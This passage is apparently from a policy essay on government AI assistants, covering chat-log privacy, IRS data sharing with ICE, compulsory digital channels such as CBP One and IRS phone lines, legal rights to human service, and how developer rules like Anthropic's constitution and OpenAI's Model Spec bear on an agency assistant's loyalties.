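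The notice is clear about the AI companies but not about what the government keeps in its own logs. The White House didn't immediately answer FedScoop's questions about how it protects privacy. At another US agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), the chatbot "does not collect information about users", according to ITA's *Privacy Program*, but the agency may still review conversations.

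Scribner reports that America.gov's notice also says to share only what is necessary, while elsewhere the site says people will get better answers if they give their "dates, state, and circumstances". Someone who has overstayed a visa reveals much more by following the second piece of advice than the first.

People may not always be able to use the America.gov chat without an account. The executive order that set up the site directs officials to connect it to Login.gov, the federal government's shared account. The White House wants Login.gov to become a universal sign-on, according to Vought's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), a memo from its budget director. People will need to identify themselves once they can file forms through the site. If the chat uses the same login, the government could link people's questions to their names.

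### A strong promise: American tax records

Section 6103 of the US tax code keeps tax returns and information about the people who file them confidential unless a listed exception applies. Congress tightened the rule in 1976, after the Nixon White House sought tax information on its opponents. An official who deliberately breaks it can go to prison for up to five years. Many immigrants without legal status relied on this protection when they filed returns that gave the IRS their addresses.

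One exception lets the IRS give certain information to federal officers investigating crimes unrelated to tax. In April 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use this exception for immigration enforcement. The agreement covered people under criminal investigation, including for staying in the country after a final removal order. The acting head of the IRS left because of it.

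On 27 June 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of people in more than 1.2 million records. The IRS wrote a program to match those records to its own files, and in August it sent ICE 47,289 records, less than 4% of the request. These covered about 46,965 people, according to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by the IRS's inspector general, TIGTA.

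Under the exception, an agency that asks for a person's tax information has to supply their name and address, even when it is asking for an address. This makes it harder for the agency to go through a list of names and ask where everyone lives.

The program accepted an address if the field contained any five- or nine-digit number, since that could be a postcode. A five-digit house number or the made-up postcode 99999 would therefore pass. The inspectors found that the IRS had sent ICE people's home addresses in response to entries like "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED" and "REFUSED TO PROVIDE U.S. ADDRESS".

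In other cases the program was too strict. If ICE gave no taxpayer number, the name and address had to match exactly, so "AVENUE" didn't match "AVE". This probably prevented some disclosures that the law would have allowed. The inspectors looked for examples of each kind of error but didn't count the errors.

ICE also hadn't met the IRS's standards for protecting tax data. Some findings from a November 2023 security review were still unresolved when the IRS sent the addresses. ICE had missed three deadlines for explaining how it would fix them, and the plan it submitted in July 2025 had no completion date. ICE then missed the next deadline, in January 2026.

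The inspectors raised the faulty matching with the IRS in November and December 2025. The IRS checked the records by hand, confirmed the problem and told Homeland Security on 23 January 2026, more than five months after sending the data. It estimated that ICE had supplied an incomplete or inadequate address for less than 5% of the 47,289, or at most about 2,400.

In February 2026, a federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement*. That is the number of addresses the IRS disclosed after matching people by taxpayer number, a process that compared names but only checked that the address field looked filled in. The IRS's far lower estimate seems to count only the addresses that were obviously defective, while the judge's figure covers all the disclosures made this way.

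The courts ruled on different questions, so their decisions conflict less than the headlines might suggest. In May 2025, a judge in another case had refused to block the agreement itself, because the exception allows some sharing for criminal investigations. An appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026. The judge who counted the violations was ruling on how the IRS had carried out the agreement. In November 2025, that judge had temporarily barred the IRS from sharing more data except in strict compliance with the exception, and the government appealed. TIGTA described both cases as ongoing in June 2026. Homeland Security and ICE have promised not to use or look at the addresses until the lawsuits end.

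These were tax records, and no public case seems to show an agency passing an assistant's logs to immigration enforcement. But a privacy notice is a much weaker promise than section 6103, because the agency can rewrite it without approval from Congress or Parliament. Chat logs may also reveal more than the address in a tax file, such as that someone knows their visa has run out.

### When help became evidence

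Therapists' notes are similar to chat logs, because both record what someone said while asking for help. In 2020, Hannah Dreier reported in the *Washington Post* on Kevin Euceda, a Honduran teenager in a US government shelter for migrant children. The government required him to see a therapist, and he thought what he said would be confidential. He told her about his time under a gang's control. The shelter system passed her notes to ICE, whose lawyers used them against him in immigration court.

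The therapist worked under the health department, but the notes went to another part of government. The therapist may have meant to help, so the dual loyalty problem can arise even without a disloyal clinician. The same could happen with a chatbot whose designers never intended its logs to be used for enforcement.

In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), by contrast, hospital staff collected evidence on purpose. A public hospital in South Carolina had agreed with the police and the local prosecutor to test some pregnant patients' urine for cocaine. Staff gave positive results to the police, who arrested 30 women. The hospital later let women avoid arrest by going into treatment, so it could argue that the threat of prosecution was meant to protect them and their babies.

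The US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the tests were unreasonable searches if the women hadn't consented. The immediate purpose of the tests was to produce evidence for the police, even though the ultimate goal may have been treatment. Justice Scalia dissented, partly because he thought that the women had given the urine voluntarily and that a hospital's reporting of what it finds isn't a search.

The majority left room for hospital staff to report crimes they discover by accident during ordinary care. The same reasoning would distinguish a chatbot that happens to receive the student's admission from one that an agency set up to ask about overstaying. This is only an analogy, because the ruling was about bodily tests, and American law generally gives people less protection for information they volunteer to the government.

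### Do people tell a machine more?

People often disclose more to a computer, at least when disclosure can't harm them. Turner and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 American teenage boys to answer sensitive questions either on paper or on a computer that read the questions aloud through headphones. Those who used the computer were at least three times as likely to report injecting drugs or having sex with another male. The gap might have been even larger if the computer had been compared with a human interviewer instead of a paper form.

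Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 adults to talk to an animated interviewer about their health and feelings. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. People who believed they were talking to a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

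People's beliefs seem to have mattered here, so the effect might shrink if a government assistant told them that staff could read the chat. That would give an agency a reason to make the warning easy to miss, which a regulator would have reason to prevent. Neither study involved an organisation that could fine or deport the people answering, so both are weak evidence about how the student would behave.

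### Does fear of sharing keep people away?

Some people avoid dealing with the state when they think one agency will tell another. In December 2018, the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,950 adults in immigrant families. About one in seven said that they or a relative had avoided a benefit such as food aid or housing help that year for fear of losing the chance of a green card. In low-income families, it was about one in five. However, they mainly feared that using benefits would count against them, rather than that a benefits office would send their address to ICE.

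Alsan and Yang's *Fear and the Safety Net* studied data sharing more directly. From 2008 to 2014, the US government introduced Secure Communities county by county. The programme checked the immigration status of everyone local police arrested. The study found that fewer Hispanic citizens signed up for food aid and subsidised health insurance after the programme reached their area. These citizens couldn't be deported, but many lived with someone who could be. The drop was smaller in cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, which supports fear as the explanation.

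The study is stronger evidence than a survey because it measures what people did, and because counties joined the programme at different times, which allows comparisons between them. But the programme also led to hundreds of thousands of deportations, so the study can't separate the fear of data sharing from the fear caused by seeing neighbours deported.

The federal government could lose a large amount of tax revenue in exchange for the 47,000 addresses that ICE got from the IRS. In April 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale projected that the agreement between the two agencies would reduce federal revenue by about $313 billion over ten years, with a range of $147 billion to $479 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from guessing how many immigrants would stop filing returns or move to jobs that pay in cash.

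The findings on disclosure and deterrence are compatible, because a chatbot may get franker answers from the people who use it while those with the most to fear never open it. An agency that looked only at its logs would then miss those who stayed away and conclude that people trusted the system.

### When should an assistant pass something on?

The case for sharing is strongest when someone's life is at risk. In 1969, a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. An assistant that received a similar message and did nothing would be hard to defend.

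Child protection is similar, since a small child can't ask for help. But neither argument justifies keeping everyone's conversations for a year. If a mother writes that her partner is hitting their son, she needs a person to respond within minutes, and a log that someone reviews next month won't help.

Automatic alerts also produce many false alarms. Suppose one chat in 10,000 contains a real threat to life, and that software catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million chats, it would flag 90 real threats and about 10,000 harmless ones, such as a complaint that "the tax office is killing me." A person therefore has to read each flagged message before anyone calls the police, and should see no more of the conversation than necessary.

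Fraud is a weaker reason to share conversations, although it costs taxpayers billions and honest claimants suffer when the public loses faith in benefits. A claimant who asks about a boyfriend staying over hasn't made a false claim and may be trying to follow the rules. Someone who intends to cheat has little reason to ask the agency first, so investigators who searched the logs for such questions would mostly find careful people. An agency can investigate fraud using claims, payments and bank records, which it already has powers to check.

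Clinicians deal with these conflicts by explaining the limits of confidentiality before the patient says anything important, and by collecting only the details they need. In Britain, the medical regulator lets doctors disclose information without consent when staying silent could put others at risk of death or serious harm. Doctors should then share as little as possible, and normally tell the patient first unless that would be dangerous. In the United States, the Taxpayer Advocate, a watchdog inside the IRS, can keep some of what taxpayers say from the rest of the agency.

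A government assistant could copy most of this by stating on its opening screen when it will pass on a chat. Judging what counts as serious harm is harder, because a doctor usually knows the patient, while software may have only one ambiguous sentence to go on.

An honest warning could also deter the student with the expired visa from asking for help. The Home Office can overlook a short overstay if the person applies within 14 days and has a good reason for being late, so a student who spends another week too nervous to ask would miss the deadline. An assistant with no login or logs could explain the rule without recording who asked.

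## What if a person cannot avoid the automated channel?

A warning that an agency can read the chat is most useful to people who can get help some other way, and many can't. Sometimes the law requires them to use the automated channel. Sometimes the alternative doesn't work, such as a helpline that staff rarely answer. Sometimes it works but costs too much. Someone who is paid by the hour and buys phone credit may not be able to afford 45 minutes on hold.

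A rule that everyone must use an app needs a different remedy from a tax office that doesn't answer the phone. A court can strike down the rule, but it can't easily make the office answer.

### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, consent counts only if people give it freely. According to recital 43, which guides how courts read the regulation, consent shouldn't be a valid ground for processing personal data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides, particularly if one is a public authority. For example, a person has little choice about ticking a consent box if they must do so to apply for a residence permit.

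Consent can still be valid when people lose nothing by refusing. European regulators give the example of a council that offers email updates about roadworks. Residents who decline can read the same news on the council's website. By the same reasoning, GOV.UK Chat can plausibly ask for consent as long as people can still read the guidance pages or phone a department. If departments closed their phone lines, that consent would mean less.

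The rule doesn't give anyone a right to another channel, though. An agency that can't rely on consent can usually rely on its public task instead. It then needs a basis in law and has to show that it needs the data. People can object, but the agency may still make them use the app.

### CBP One

The clearest example of the law forcing people to use an automated channel is CBP One, an app from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). From January 2023 to January 2025, it was the main way to get an asylum appointment at the Mexican border. Software checked users' faces and decided who got an appointment, though the app had no chatbot.

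Officials first described the app as voluntary. One told the White House budget office that people could still go directly to a border post, according to the American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025). But from May 2023, most people who had travelled through a third country without seeking asylum there needed an appointment to stay eligible for asylum in the United States. The rule made exceptions for illiteracy, language barriers, serious technical failures and similar obstacles, but the government didn't explain how officers would decide who qualified. The app still asked users to consent before it used their camera or location.

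Users had to request an appointment again every day. An algorithm selected who got one and reserved a share of places for those who had registered earliest. Those selected had 23 hours to accept and had to take another selfie to confirm.

The app worked only in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole. The government advised speakers of other languages to ask someone for help, which exposed some of them to fraud. African and Haitian users reported that the face check often failed on darker skin. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CBP hadn't formally assessed such risks before it opened the app to migrants. FedScoop reported that some errors occurred because users submitted far more face scans than the contractor had expected. At least ten people also registered hundreds of times to improve their odds.

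By early 2024, CBP had fixed some of these problems by repairing the photo bug and replacing first come, first served with the lottery, according to KPBS (2024), a San Diego broadcaster. Haitians got the second-largest number of appointments in Tijuana in 2023, so the face check can't have permanently kept most of them out.

The shortage of appointments was harder to fix. According to ArcaMax, CBP received an average of 282,824 requests a day in July 2024, and it offered about 1,450 places a day. If each request had covered one person and the draw had been random, each person would have had about a 0.5% chance of getting a place each day. The average wait would have been about 195 days, and 15% of people would still have been waiting after a year. Reserving places for the earliest registrations should have made very long waits less common. Human Rights First (2024), an advocacy group, reported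 waits of up to seven months, but inewsource (2024) met a family who had been in Tijuana for more than a year after fleeing death threats.

Texas sued, arguing that the government was unlawfully using the app to manage the border, and a judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Migrant groups also sued, arguing that the government was unlawfully turning away people without appointments. None of the lawsuits had produced a final ruling on the app when the Trump administration ended the appointments on 20 January 2025 and cancelled about 30,000 existing ones. In March 2025, CBP replaced the app with CBP Home, which people in the United States can use to tell the government that they intend to leave.

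The government also later cancelled parole, a temporary permission to stay, for people who had entered through the app. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered it to restore parole for more than 900,000 of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Termination of App-Linked Parole Reversed By Judge* (2026). The judge held that the department should first have determined that the parole had served its purpose. A spokesperson called the ruling "blatant judicial activism", according to The Spokesman-Review.

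A different ruling weakened the argument that border posts must offer an alternative to an app. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided 6–3 that the duty to inspect asylum seekers covers only those who have crossed the border, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado*. The case was about an older practice of turning people back at the border, but someone on the Mexican side who can't use a future app would probably struggle to demand an inspection under the same law.

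### Denmark's digital post and Britain's eVisas

Denmark compels far more people to use a digital channel, and does so with more care. Since November 2014, it has sent official letters to residents aged 15 and over through a digital mailbox. A letter counts as delivered once it's in the mailbox, so someone who doesn't log in can miss a deadline.

People can apply for an exemption to get paper letters instead. Accepted reasons include a disability, having no computer at home, language difficulties and trouble getting the national electronic ID. Roughly one person in twenty is exempt. Others let a relative read their post.

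The exemption works only if someone still delivers letters. PostNord, which Denmark and Sweden jointly own, stopped delivering them in Denmark at the end of 2025, and a private firm took over.

Britain has gone further with immigration status. Most physical residence permits expired at the end of 2024, and the Home Office now keeps proof of status online as an eVisa. To start a job or rent a flat, a migrant logs in, generates a code and gives it to the employer or landlord, who checks it on a government website. The Home Office offers help with the account but doesn't generally issue a card as a backup, whereas a Danish resident with an exemption has a letter to show. If the site is down or shows the wrong status, the migrant can lose the job while officials correct the record.

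### The 2026 tax season

American taxpayers can still phone the IRS, but in the 2026 filing season they often couldn't reach anyone. The agency had cut its staff from about 102,000 to 74,000. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from the watchdog inside the IRS, gives these figures up to 18 April:

| Phone line | Calls an employee answered | Average wait |
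|---|---|---|
| Main account lines | 59% | 8 minutes |
| Compliance and other lines | 34% | 27 minutes |
| Payment plans and debts | 31% | 45 minutes |
| Identity checks | 19% | 20 minutes |

The 59% figure excludes calls that went to voice bots. When those are included, employees answered 21% of the 32.8 million calls to the main account lines. Among people who wanted an employee, the share who reached one is probably between 21% and 59%, because the bots satisfied some callers.

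The identity check line, which answered 19% of calls, is for people whose returns the IRS has held because it suspects that someone else filed them. *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (Hussein, 2026) mistakenly describes it as the line for identity theft victims, who have a separate line that answered 41%. Most people who call the identity check line have probably done nothing wrong and aren't victims of theft. By mid-April, 887,000 taxpayers had verified their returns, while the IRS had confirmed 59,000 cases of theft.

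Those callers can't get their refund until they prove who they are. Some can do it online, but one version of the IRS's letter offers only the phone. If each call had an independent 19% chance of getting through, someone who called five times would have a 35% chance of never getting through (0.81^5).

Refunds by paper cheque show how an agency can hide an alternative. The IRS sent about four million notices to people who hadn't given valid bank details, telling them to go online to add an account or ask for a cheque. People could also ask by phone, but the notices didn't mention this or give the number. Recipients had a median income under $53,000. Anyone who didn't reply waited about six weeks for a cheque, compared with about one week the year before.

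People who get through usually receive the right answer, but not always good service. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) reports that auditors found problems in 52 of 200 recorded calls from early 2025. Employees gave wrong information in 14. In 22, the call dropped, the employee hung up, or a promised transfer never happened.

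### Did AI cause the shortage?

The timing suggests that the bots did not cause the fall in calls answered by IRS employees. Voice bot and chatbot sessions rose about fivefold in the 2025 season, yet employees' phone service stayed similar to earlier years, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). In 2026, calls to voice bots rose by only 4%, while the number of calls that employees answered fell by 20%. Staffing had changed by then, with the division that answers phones losing about 26% of its employees, according to Chen's *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance* (2026).

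Managers also chose to answer fewer calls. The same employees handle phones and letters, and in 2023, when the IRS aimed for very good phone service, those employees spent up to 34% of their phone time waiting for a call. The Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, had recommended moving some of them to paperwork. Shifting staff to letters meant some people waited less for the IRS to handle theirs, but the backlog of work that needs a person still grew by about 17%.

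The bots did little to make up for the lost staff. They completed 17% of their calls, and 46% of their callers went on to an employee. Employees answered 2.5 million fewer calls than the year before, while the bots took about a million more. At a 17% completion rate, those extra calls would have replaced only about 170,000 of the calls that employees no longer answered. The bots may have improved since 2025, but there is no published completion rate for 2025.

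Other automation helped much more. Americans filed about 98% of individual returns electronically, and most got their refunds without needing an employee's help. Without this automation, the staff cuts would have done much more damage.

Officials used AI as an excuse for staff cuts at the IRS. In May 2025, the Treasury Secretary told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would partly make up for the lost staff, but auditors later found that the IRS had also cut people who supported its AI work, according to FedScoop. IRS officials also credited chatbots with reducing phone demand, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded that the officials couldn't substantiate this claim.

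### Who is left out

Age makes the largest difference to internet use. In early 2020, 54% of British people aged 75 and over had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 99% of those aged 16 to 44, according to the Office for National Statistics. The figure for disabled adults was 81%. These shares have probably risen since, but someone who can make a video call may still fail an online identity check that asks for a passport scan and a selfie.

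About 8% of Americans aged five and over speak English less than "very well," according to Census Bureau surveys. AI could help this group most, since a chatbot can offer dozens of languages at little extra cost. But asylum testimony needs much better translation than directions do.

Homeless people often have phones but can't depend on them. In a 2017 study of homeless adults in Los Angeles who were about to move into housing, Harmony Rhoades and colleagues found that 94% had a mobile phone, but a third hadn't used the internet in the previous three months. Someone whose phone is stolen can also lose access to any account that sends login codes by text.

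Prisoners are the most excluded. England and Wales hold about 87,000, and most have no access to the open internet. A prisoner who needs to answer a benefits letter depends on the post, a relative or prison staff.

We can't add these groups together, because many people belong to several of them. An 80-year-old refugee with poor eyesight appears in three.

### What the law requires

France has the most detailed court ruling. In 2021, the government made people apply online for some residence permits. In June 2022, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled that the state can require this only if people keep normal access to the service and can exercise their rights. Because these applications are complicated and failing to complete one can have serious consequences, the government must also help people who struggle with the website. If someone still can't apply because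 of how the site is designed or works, the government must offer another way to apply. The court struck down the rules because they didn't guarantee this alternative.

After the ruling, the government added an alternative to the online system in 2023, but applicants can use it only if the official support service has failed to solve their problem. In December 2024, France's Defender of Rights, a national ombudsman, reported that people were still losing jobs and benefits because of faults in the online system.

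In Brussels, a 2024 law on digital public services requires offices to keep a counter, a phone service and a postal address, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. A group of associations asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul parts of the law, fearing that offices would use the exception to close their counters. That fear is reasonable, because an office that has already cut its counter staff can more easily argue that restoring them would be a burden.

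Two Swiss cantons have put a right to an offline life in their constitutions. More than 90% of voters approved it in Geneva in 2023 and in Neuchâtel in 2024. The wording is broad and sets no opening hours or waiting times. No court seems to have relied on the right yet to order an office to keep a counter open.

Spain passed a law in December 2025 that entitles customers of large companies and essential services, such as electricity, to speak to a person. The companies must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and they have about a year to comply with the law. But the law only covers customer service, so it doesn't help someone phoning about a tax penalty or a visa.

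Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers public bodies and lets people ask for human intervention after a significant decision that software made without meaningful human involvement. It doesn't help someone who needs to ask a question before any decision, or someone whose case an official decided after reading an AI summary.

Since 1998, US law has required the IRS to offer callers, "in appropriate circumstances", the option of talking to an employee. The phone menus offer that option, but the law sets no minimum share of calls that an employee must answer. The IRS could therefore argue that it complied even on the line where employees answered 19% of calls.

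### The case for compulsory channels

Before the CBP One app, thousands of migrants slept outside the Tijuana crossing to keep their chance of getting in, and local officials told KPBS that the app brought order. CBP also credits it with increasing capacity and cutting out smugglers, according to Fox News. Nearly 905,000 people got appointments in under two years. For a parent with small children, a phone lottery may be much fairer than a queue that favors people who can sleep outside the longest.

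Elsewhere, the case for requiring people to use the automated channel is mostly about money and speed. Electronic payments are cheaper than cheques and harder to steal. The IRS took an average of 36 days to process a paper tax return in the 2025 financial year. An agency that offers both channels to everyone has to keep paying for the old one, so it saves much less.

But agencies can get most of these savings without making digital channels mandatory. In 2026, Americans who prepared their own tax returns filed 64.8 million of them electronically, though they could have used paper. When nearly everyone already prefers the digital channel, requiring it mainly affects the people who find it hardest to use and saves the agency little.

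Many defenders of compulsory channels accept that there must be exceptions. Collins wants the IRS to be "digital-first, but not digital-only". Denmark has exemptions, and even the CBP One rule had written exceptions. In September 2024, Human Rights First (2024) asked CBP to admit people who couldn't use the app because of illiteracy, language or disability, which would have made those exceptions usable.

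An agency should print the phone number for its human fallback on every notice, and give the staff who answer access to the caller's file and the authority to fix the problem. New York's live chat for food aid failed because its staff had neither.

Deadlines should also pause while someone is trying to get through. A taxpayer who rings the debt line five times without an answer can still face penalties for paying late. Agencies already log incoming calls, so they could pause the deadline for anyone who tried and failed to reach them, which would also give agencies an incentive to answer the phone.

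## Whose interests should the assistant serve when person and agency disagree?

Someone has to decide what an agency's assistant should say when a truthful answer could cost the person money. Suppose a woman who claims Universal Credit as a single person writes, "My partner stays three nights a week. Do I have to report it?"

British couples who live together as if they were married have to claim benefits jointly. The law does not set a number of nights together that makes two people a couple. Officials look at whether they share a household and money, how settled the relationship is, whether they are raising children together, and whether other people regard them as a couple. If a woman's partner stays with her three nights a week, she is probably still single for benefit purposes if he has his own flat and pays the bills there, but probably not if he has no other home and drives a lorry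 the other four nights. She has to report any change that she could reasonably expect to affect her claim, which may include borderline changes.

A single person aged 25 or over gets about £425 a month before any help with rent. If her partner takes home £2,000 a month, a joint claim would pay nothing, because the benefit falls by 55p for each pound of earnings. If the assistant wrongly leads her to claim jointly, she loses about £5,100 a year. If it wrongly tells her she can keep claiming as a single person, she could owe the same amount after a year. The department can recover an overpayment even when its own mistake caused it.

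### The agency's instrument

The political scientist Herman Finer argued in 1941 that elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as is technically feasible, rather than let them decide their own course. Software makes much more detail feasible, because one system prompt reaches every user, whereas a minister can't dictate what thousands of clerks say. Robert Armstrong, the head of Britain's civil service, took a similar view in 1985, writing that the civil service has no constitutional personality separate from the elected government. On this view, a chatbot shouldn't act on its own idea of how generous benefits ought to be, because nobody elected the chatbot or its developer. Parliament makes the rules, the minister answers for them, and a claimant who loses out can go to a tribunal.

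An assistant built this way would probably tell the woman to report the arrangement and give her a link to the form. It wouldn't explain how officials decide whether two people are a couple, because that could help someone tailor their story.

If her partner does have his own flat, this answer could cost her money, because she might assume that she has to claim jointly or an official might misjudge her report. The government saves money when real couples report early, but its staff also have to investigate people who were single all along. The damage to trust is probably worse, because careful claimants will stop asking questions once they hear that one led to an investigation.

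Finer's argument also depends on ministers and courts finding out what goes wrong. Robodebt ran for about four years before the Australian government abandoned it. And Parliament can't hold a minister to account for a system prompt it has never read.

### An impartial official

Britain's Civil Service Code, which has had a basis in statute since 2010, requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must serve the government whatever its party, but they may not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or others, or ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. Carl Friedrich, Finer's main opponent, defended a similar idea in 1940. He thought officials should also answer to professional standards, because legislators can't foresee every case.

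In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They are especially concerned about government. A government that wants to do something illegal needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that check.

An impartial assistant would tell the woman that no set number of nights decides the matter, list the factors officials consider, and explain when she has to report. It would also tell her that she can challenge a decision and that the department can read the chat.

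She would still have to apply the test to her own life, and an honest mistake could leave her in debt. Some people would tailor their accounts to fit the list, which would cost some public money. But the department already publishes its criteria, so a determined cheat can find them. Claimants would have more reason to trust this assistant because it states their rights along with their duties.

An agency's assistant usually gets its information about the law from the agency, which can bias it. For example, the IRS and the courts have often disagreed about who can deduct the cost of an MBA. An assistant that treats the agency's guidance as the law will favor the agency without appearing to. To be impartial, it would have to mention that the law is unsettled.

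### A fiduciary of the person

A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests, such as a lawyer or a trustee. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies should owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Like a doctor's patients, users depend on the company, reveal a great deal to it and can't easily check what it does with the information.

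*AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) makes a broader proposal. It calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put users' interests first. It treats loyalty as one value to weigh alongside others, including fairness and accountability. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns the theory into a design procedure. The designer studies the setting, identifies the principals, works out their best interests and builds the system to serve those interests loyally and carefully.

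A fiduciary assistant would first ask the woman whether her partner has his own home and who pays for what. It might then say that she is probably single for benefit purposes, suggest that she keep a copy of his tenancy agreement, and warn her to report it promptly if he gives up the flat. It wouldn't pass on the conversation, but it wouldn't help her hide a partner who had moved in, since even a lawyer can't help a client commit fraud.

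This is probably the most useful answer for the claimant, provided it's right. Some borderline couples would go unreported for longer, which would cost public money, although others would report sooner because someone had explained the risk of debt. The effect on trust depends on whether the department keeps its promise of confidentiality. People tell a confidential adviser more than they tell an official, so breaking that promise does more harm than an honest warning would have.

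In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea, pointing out that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits its users. Their objection applies even more strongly to governments. A benefits department owes something to taxpayers and to other claimants, so Benthall and Shekman's procedure is hard to apply once the designer has to identify the principals.

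The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) that the state is a fiduciary of everyone under its power. A fiduciary with millions of beneficiaries whose interests conflict can't take one person's side, so his argument gives little support to an assistant loyal to the individual. The state has to treat all its beneficiaries fairly, which is roughly what the Civil Service Code already requires of officials.

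### Two assistants

If one assistant can't serve both sides, the state could pay for two. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall made the classic argument for this in a 1958 report to the American Bar Association. They warned that when one person has to develop both sides of a case and also decide it, that person tends to settle early on a familiar pattern and stop looking for facts that don't fit, whereas advocates keep the question open longer. The Cape Town working group relied on a similar idea when it wanted one doctor to treat an asylum seeker and another to evaluate them.

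Under this arrangement, the department's assistant would tell the woman the rule and how to report a change, then offer her a link to an independent assistant. The independent assistant would ask about the flat and the bills, give her advice and not share the conversation with the department.

She would have to know about the second assistant and make the effort to use it, perhaps after she had already told the first one too much. The state would pay for both and would also lose more appeals, though mostly over money it owed. But trust is easier to sustain when it is clear whom each assistant works for.

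In 2019, the British government began funding Help to Claim, a scheme in which the charity Citizens Advice helps people apply for Universal Credit. The scheme covers people only until their first full payment, so this woman would need the charity's general advice service instead. Help to Claim shows that a department can fund help for the people whose claims it decides, but also that the department sets the limits of that help.

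Many people already use a second assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. But a commercial chatbot can serve interests other than the user's, such as those of advertisers, and people who can pay for a stronger model may get better advice than those who can't.

All four positions forbid the assistant to lie about the rules or help conceal a partner. They disagree about whether it should explain the test before asking the claimant for a report, whether it should help her apply the test to her own case, and who may read what she wrote. An agency can honestly run an impartial assistant that explains the rules and tells people how to challenge the agency. But it can't credibly promise a claimant undivided loyalty while it decides her claim, so advice given solely in her interest has to come from outside the agency.

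### What the developers' rules allow

The companies that build the models have their own rules for such conflicts. Anthropic set out its rules in a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats those of a fairly trusted employer, and follow them if they plausibly have a legitimate reason. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default:

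- tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere
- refer them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk
- never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks
- never deceive or manipulate them against their interests
- refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against them, such as unauthorised data collection
- treat them with basic dignity.

A benefits department that used Claude could therefore tell it to stick to published guidance, keep answers to two sentences and give no advice. But the department couldn't make Claude tell the woman that spending three nights a week together automatically makes two people a couple, at least if Claude followed its constitution.

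Omissions are harder to classify. Under the constitution, Claude should volunteer relevant information by default, but an operator's legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. Anthropic also forbids Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing. An instruction never to mention appeals would probably break the rules, but an instruction to be brief wouldn't, even though brevity could cost a carer thousands of pounds. The constitution also can't stop the department from lawfully passing the chat log to its fraud team, because Claude plays no part in that and can't refuse.

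OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of precedence in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both sets of limits. A benefits department that built an assistant on an OpenAI model would be the developer, so its instructions would normally outrank the claimant's.

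Two of the other values help the claimant. OpenAI defines human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours explaining the couple test over just telling her to fill in a form. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. But it's unclear how much weight these values carry against an instruction to be brief. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

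The previous Spec set some limits that developers couldn't override, including a ban on using the models for targeted or large-scale exclusion and manipulation. Other promises, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, applied only to OpenAI's own consumer products. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so an agency probably still doesn't have to show users the instructions it gives the assistant.

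Government customers can get exceptions to AI companies' usual rules. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company has others for specialised uses. In 2024 it announced that it could adjust its usage restrictions to fit the missions and legal powers of selected government customers, for example by allowing foreign intelligence analysis. It kept its bans on censorship, disinformation campaigns and domestic surveillance. OpenAI has offered custom models for national security since 2025. Neither company seems to have announced an exception for a public assistant in tax or benefits, but governments rarely publish such contracts in full, so we can't rule one out.

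Even without exceptions, the claimant can do little to enforce these protections. She isn't a party to the contract, can't read the system prompt and may never learn that an instruction broke the developer's rules. An agency that dislikes the rules can also switch suppliers.

### When the government disagrees with its own records

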